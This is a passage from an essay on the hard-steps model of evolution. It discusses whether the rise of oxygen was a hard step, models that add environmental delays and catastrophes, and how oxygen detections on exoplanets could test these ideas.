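The human threshold is hard to generalize because it is the least oxygen *Homo sapiens* can live on, and our ancestors evolved in oxygen-rich air. A lineage that had always lived in thinner air might have evolved large brains with less oxygen. The threshold for fire depends on chemistry, so it should apply to any species that needs open flames to make metal.

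### Was the rise of oxygen itself a hard step?

Oxygenic photosynthesis is one of the five candidate hard steps, and it must evolve on a planet before the later windows can open. If it is hard, the environment that humans needed in order to evolve was itself the result of a hard step.

In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter discussed a proposal by some scientists to treat the need for oxygen as an astrophysical limit, which would cut the time that Earth has been suitable for large animals from nearly 5 billion years to less than 1 billion. If 5 billion years remained, we would have arrived very early in the window, and no hard step would be needed. If only 1 billion remained, we would be near the middle of a window of about 2 billion years, which suggests one or two hard steps.

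Carter thought it difficult to explain with astrophysics why oxygen rose so late. He followed the palaeontologist William Schopf, who attributed the rise to evolution. Oxygen builds up when sediment buries dead organisms before their carbon can recombine with the oxygen. Schopf suggested that sexual reproduction sped up evolution, leading to more kinds of organisms and more burial. If the rise of oxygen was a hard step, or followed directly from one, the wait for it counts as part of the window, and Carter could keep his estimate of four to eight steps.

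Mills and colleagues think the Great Oxidation needed only time once oxygenic photosynthesis existed. It may have taken about 100,000 years, or hundreds of millions if it also depended on changes in volcanoes and the crust. They concede that if such changes were unlikely in the time available, the hard-steps model would survive with "geologic" hard steps in place of biological ones.

Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025), in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, tested how reliably the origin of oxygenic photosynthesis leads to the Great Oxidation. Their computer model tracks carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus as they move between rocks, ocean and air. Oxygen stays scarce while methane and other gases destroy it as fast as it forms. When photosynthesis outpaces the supply of these gases by enough, an ozone layer begins to form. Ozone slows the reactions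 that destroy oxygen, and oxygen levels then rise sharply.

In the model, the earliest origins of oxygenic photosynthesis led to the latest oxidation. Living things need phosphorus, which rivers carry to the sea from weathered rock. When photosynthesis started early, dead organisms sank into an oxygen-free deep ocean and took phosphorus with them into the sediment, where it stayed until the air held enough oxygen to weather it out. When photosynthesis started after the phosphorus at Earth's surface had passed about 20 percent of today's amount, oxygen rose almost at once. In the standard run, phosphorus passed that threshold about 3.25 billion years ago. Rocks from the period give this mechanism some support. According to *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event*, phosphorus and a chemical sign of biological productivity rose and fell together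 in marine sediments as the air gained oxygen.

This partly supports the environmental model, because on a planet with Earth's rocks, oxidation does follow photosynthesis as long as some microbes can also fix nitrogen. But the delay ranges from almost nothing to billions of years, and a planet with a long enough delay would become uninhabitable before intelligent life could evolve. Donoghue and colleagues conclude that if the model is right, our existence required oxygenic photosynthesis to evolve relatively late. Earth's chemistry would then be subject to the same selection effect as its biology, so we couldn't assume that oxygenation here took a typical amount of time.

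### Why a planet's clock should match the Sun's

Carter was struck that evolution took about as long as the Sun will last. If the rise of oxygen set the pace of evolution, a similar coincidence needs explaining, because oxygen might have taken 100 million or 100 billion years to accumulate.

Mills and colleagues suggest that Earth may have been slow and that other planets may have changed much faster. This doesn't remove the coincidence, because if most planets were faster, most observers would live on younger planets than ours, and our late arrival would be puzzling for the reason Carter gave against fast evolution. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* cites the astrobiologist Christopher McKay, who argued that plate tectonics kept Earth's oxygen low and that a planet without it might reach complex life in as little as 100 million years. If such planets are common and suitable for observers,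 it is odd that we arrived so late.

A better answer is that we know more about planets than about evolution. Carter's case against a match relied on our not knowing the average time for evolution to within many orders of magnitude. The range for geological processes is narrower, because Earth's interior cools over billions of years and the supply of oxygen-destroying gases falls with it. If oxygenation could take anywhere from 0.3 to 30 billion years on planets like Earth, with equal probability for each factor of ten, the chance that it would fall within a factor of two of the Sun's lifetime is 30 percent, so a match wouldn't be much of a coincidence. That range is only a guess, but it would have to be vastly wider to restore Carter's objection.

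The two clocks could also be physically linked. In 1999 the astrophysicist Mario Livio, in *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, gave an example involving ultraviolet light. Life on land needs an ozone layer, and ozone forms from oxygen. Livio assumed that the first oxygen came from ultraviolet light splitting water vapour, so that it accumulated faster around hotter stars, which emit more of this light and die sooner. From this he derived the approximate relation

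$$\frac{\tau_l}{\tau_*}\approx 0.4\left(\frac{\tau_*}{\tau_\odot}\right)^{1.7},$$

where $\tau_l$ is the time until life can appear on land, $\tau_*$ is the star's lifetime and $\tau_\odot$ is the Sun's. For a star like the Sun, land life appears after 40 percent of the star's lifetime. For a star that lasts 1.7 times as long, it appears only as the star dies. Because longer-lived stars are more numerous, most civilizations would find that evolution on their planet took a time comparable to their star's lifetime, even if civilizations were common.

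Livio offered this only to show that a link is possible. He noted that if stars of the same kind varied too widely, Carter's argument would apply again. The chemistry also now looks wrong. Livio's first phase raises oxygen to about a thousandth of today's level without life, but the review by Donoghue and colleagues puts the level before life at around one part in a trillion, some 200 million times lower than Livio's figure. If photosynthesis supplied the oxygen, the link to the star's ultraviolet light is much weaker.

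### Open windows and single origins

A change in the global environment should affect many lineages at once. If low oxygen was the only thing preventing a transition, several lineages that already had the other necessary features should have made that transition at about the same time. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that biologists generally expect this pattern.

Complex multicellularity fits the model fairly well. Watson dates the divergence of the lineages that led to animals, fungi and complex algae to around 800 million years ago, and several of them later evolved large bodies. Eukaryotic cells and oxygenic photosynthesis each have only one known origin, so the model can explain them only if evidence of other origins has been lost or the first lineage blocked the others.

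Blocking and open windows are hard to combine because together they limit how long the average wait for a step can be. Blocking works well only if the wait is much longer than the time the first lineage takes to spread, which was a million years in the earlier example. The wait also has to be no more than a few hundred million years, or the step begins to look hard. This range of about two orders of magnitude is wide enough to be plausible, but the model depends on several steps all falling within it, or on extinction having removed the evidence of other origins.

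### Adding delays to the hard-steps model

Watson accepts that the environment slowed evolution but still argues that it required hard steps. He regards a hard step as the start of a long transformation of the whole planet, during which the next step can't happen. Oxygen failed to accumulate for about half a billion years after oxygenic photosynthesis evolved, and eukaryotes diversified for more than a billion years after they originated. Watson suggests that algae and fungi then formed partnerships like lichens, which spread over the continents and broke down rock. This drew carbon dioxide out of the air and helped to cause global glaciations. Small populations isolated by the ice may have evolved the close cooperation between cells that animal bodies need.

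Let $T$ be the length of the habitable window and $D$ the total of the periods in which no step can happen. If we cut these periods out, the remaining time $T-D$ behaves like the original model, with $n$ steps dividing it into $n+1$ pieces of equal average length. Putting the delays back, the expected time of the last step is

$$D+\frac{n(T-D)}{n+1}=\frac{nT+D}{n+1}.$$

Setting this equal to our arrival time $A$ gives $n=(A-D)/(T-A)$. Watson uses a window of about 5.7 billion years and an arrival time of 4.5 billion years. The best fit is then about four steps if there were no delays, and between two and three if the delays add up to 1.5 billion years. In the second case, one step is the appearance of humans, and Watson thinks the one or two earlier steps were most likely oxygenic photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell.

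| Total delay (billion years) | Steps, if the window is 5.7 billion years | Steps, if the window is 6.3 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The last row follows the reading of Mills and colleagues, in which nothing like us was possible until about 400 million years ago. No hard step is then needed to explain our date, though a single one would still fit it well. Which of the two models we end up with therefore depends on how much of the past we count as time when the next step was impossible. We have to learn that from geology, because we can't infer it from our arrival date.

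The delays are uncertain too. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* reports that many geochemical studies place oxygenic photosynthesis up to 600 million years before the Great Oxidation. If it instead evolved just before, as others think, Watson's total delay falls to about a billion years and the best-fitting number of hard steps rises to 2.9. The margin of error is also wide, since with a delay of 1.5 billion years, we arrived 71 percent of the way through the time open to hard steps, which is compatible with any number of steps from one to ten.

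Watson admits that the origin of the eukaryotic cell may not have been a hard step, since it came fairly soon after the Great Oxidation. He also treats the delays as fixed. If they vary from planet to planet, observers will tend to live where the delays were short, so a typical planet may take longer than Earth did to reach each stage.

### Catastrophes that reset the clock

Carter briefly considered rates that change over time in his 2007 paper, but he thought the refinement wasn't worth the trouble because the random scatter in the dates would hide its effect. This is fair if the rates drift modestly, but not if a step was impossible for billions of years or if something kept undoing it.

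Milan Ćirković, Branislav Vukotić and Ivana Dragićević develop the second possibility in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*. Gamma-ray bursts, which are enormous explosions of stars, were more frequent in the past, and by one calculation a burst could be lethal to eukaryotes across much of the galaxy. If the bursts kept destroying complex life until they became rare, complex life would now be emerging on many planets at roughly the same time. The pace of evolution on each planet would then depend on the history of the galaxy, and Carter's assumption of independence would fail. *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (2007) suggests, on similar grounds, that Earth may be "rare in time, not in space".

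Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall tested this idea with a model of five fairly quick steps, which would succeed on 97 percent of planets if there were no catastrophes. They added catastrophes that undo the last three steps and become rarer over time. Intelligence arrives late in this model, but the early steps, which the catastrophes don't affect, happen quickly. The early steps were apparently slower on Earth. Eukaryotes took more than a billion years to appear, and early eukaryotes lived in the ocean, where gamma-ray bursts do much less damage than on land.

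Arrival times in the gamma-ray burst model also vary widely, so some civilizations should be hundreds of millions of years older than ours, yet we see no sign of them. The fossil record doesn't show animals with growing brains being wiped out again and again, and animals large enough to carry a human-sized brain have existed for hundreds of millions of years. Estimates of how often a burst causes a mass extinction on Earth range from once in 170 million years to once in 13.8 billion, and at the lower rate bursts could hardly have set the timetable. These are good reasons to doubt that bursts explain our late arrival, though milder local disasters may still have slowed particular steps.

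Catastrophes can also make hard steps look easy. If a catastrophe can undo earlier steps, the gaps between steps will tend to be shorter on planets where all of them are completed. Competition from an evolutionary dead end has the same effect. Watson had argued that at most one of the innovations that led to the first cells could have been hard, since they all happened within a few hundred million years. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall reply that all of them could have been hard if life was fragile until the last one occurred. Unlike delays, which reduce the estimated number of hard steps, catastrophes can increase it.

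### What the air of other planets could show

Mills and colleagues set out the two models' opposite predictions about Earth-like planets around other stars. Our existence required an oxygen-rich atmosphere on Earth but not on any other planet, so the observer filter doesn't apply to those planets.

| What is hard | What planets like Earth should mostly show |
|---|---|
| The origin of life | No gases produced by life |
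| Oxygenic photosynthesis, or the rise of oxygen | Signs of life, but no lasting oxygen |
| Nothing | Signs of life without oxygen on young planets, and with oxygen on older ones |

Watson makes the second prediction, that astronomers may find planets resembling the early Earth but almost certainly won't find one with air like ours. He suggests that detecting oxygen or ozone could falsify the hard-steps hypothesis, but such a detection would count only against the idea that oxygenic photosynthesis is hard. Carter's two-step version, in which the hard steps are the eukaryotic cell and intelligence, predicts that photosynthesis is common. Carter wrote in 2007 that finding photosynthesis on other planets might decisively refute his five-step and six-step versions.

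The number of detections also matters. Suppose astronomers examine 20 planets that have had life and suitable conditions for 4 billion years. If oxygenic photosynthesis takes 30 billion years on average, about one planet in eight has it, and the chance of finding at least one is 93 percent. If it takes a trillion years, the chance is 8 percent. Finding a single oxygen-rich planet would therefore be strong evidence against the longest waits, but the step could still be moderately hard. Finding oxygen on most of the old planets would be much stronger evidence that the step is easy.

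Oxygen alone doesn't prove photosynthesis. Ultraviolet light can split water vapour, and if the hydrogen escapes to space, the oxygen stays behind. A lifeless planet that loses its ocean in a runaway greenhouse could build up a thick oxygen atmosphere this way. Watson therefore recommends looking for methane alongside oxygen. The two gases destroy each other, so finding both suggests that something keeps replacing them. The Galileo spacecraft found this combination in Earth's air.

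An inhabited planet can also appear to have no oxygen. Donoghue and colleagues report support for an oxygen level of about 10 percent of today's through most of the Proterozoic, but the lowest estimates are less than 1 percent. A lack of detectable oxygen on a distant planet could therefore mean that photosynthesis never evolved there, or that it evolved but too little of the gas has accumulated.

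Astronomers can't yet carry out the test. Donoghue and colleagues say that the easiest atmospheres to observe are those of large gas planets that pass in front of small, faint stars, and that detecting the air of rocky planets around red dwarfs such as Trappist-1 is at the limit of what current telescopes can do. Red dwarfs are also poorly suited to the test because their dim red light would make oxygenic photosynthesis harder to evolve. A fairer test needs planets around stars like the Sun, which are among the targets of the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a planned NASA space telescope. *Early Exploration of the Scientific Discovery Space for the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2026) describes what the telescope might study and how to recognize signs of life and interpret them given the planet's environment.
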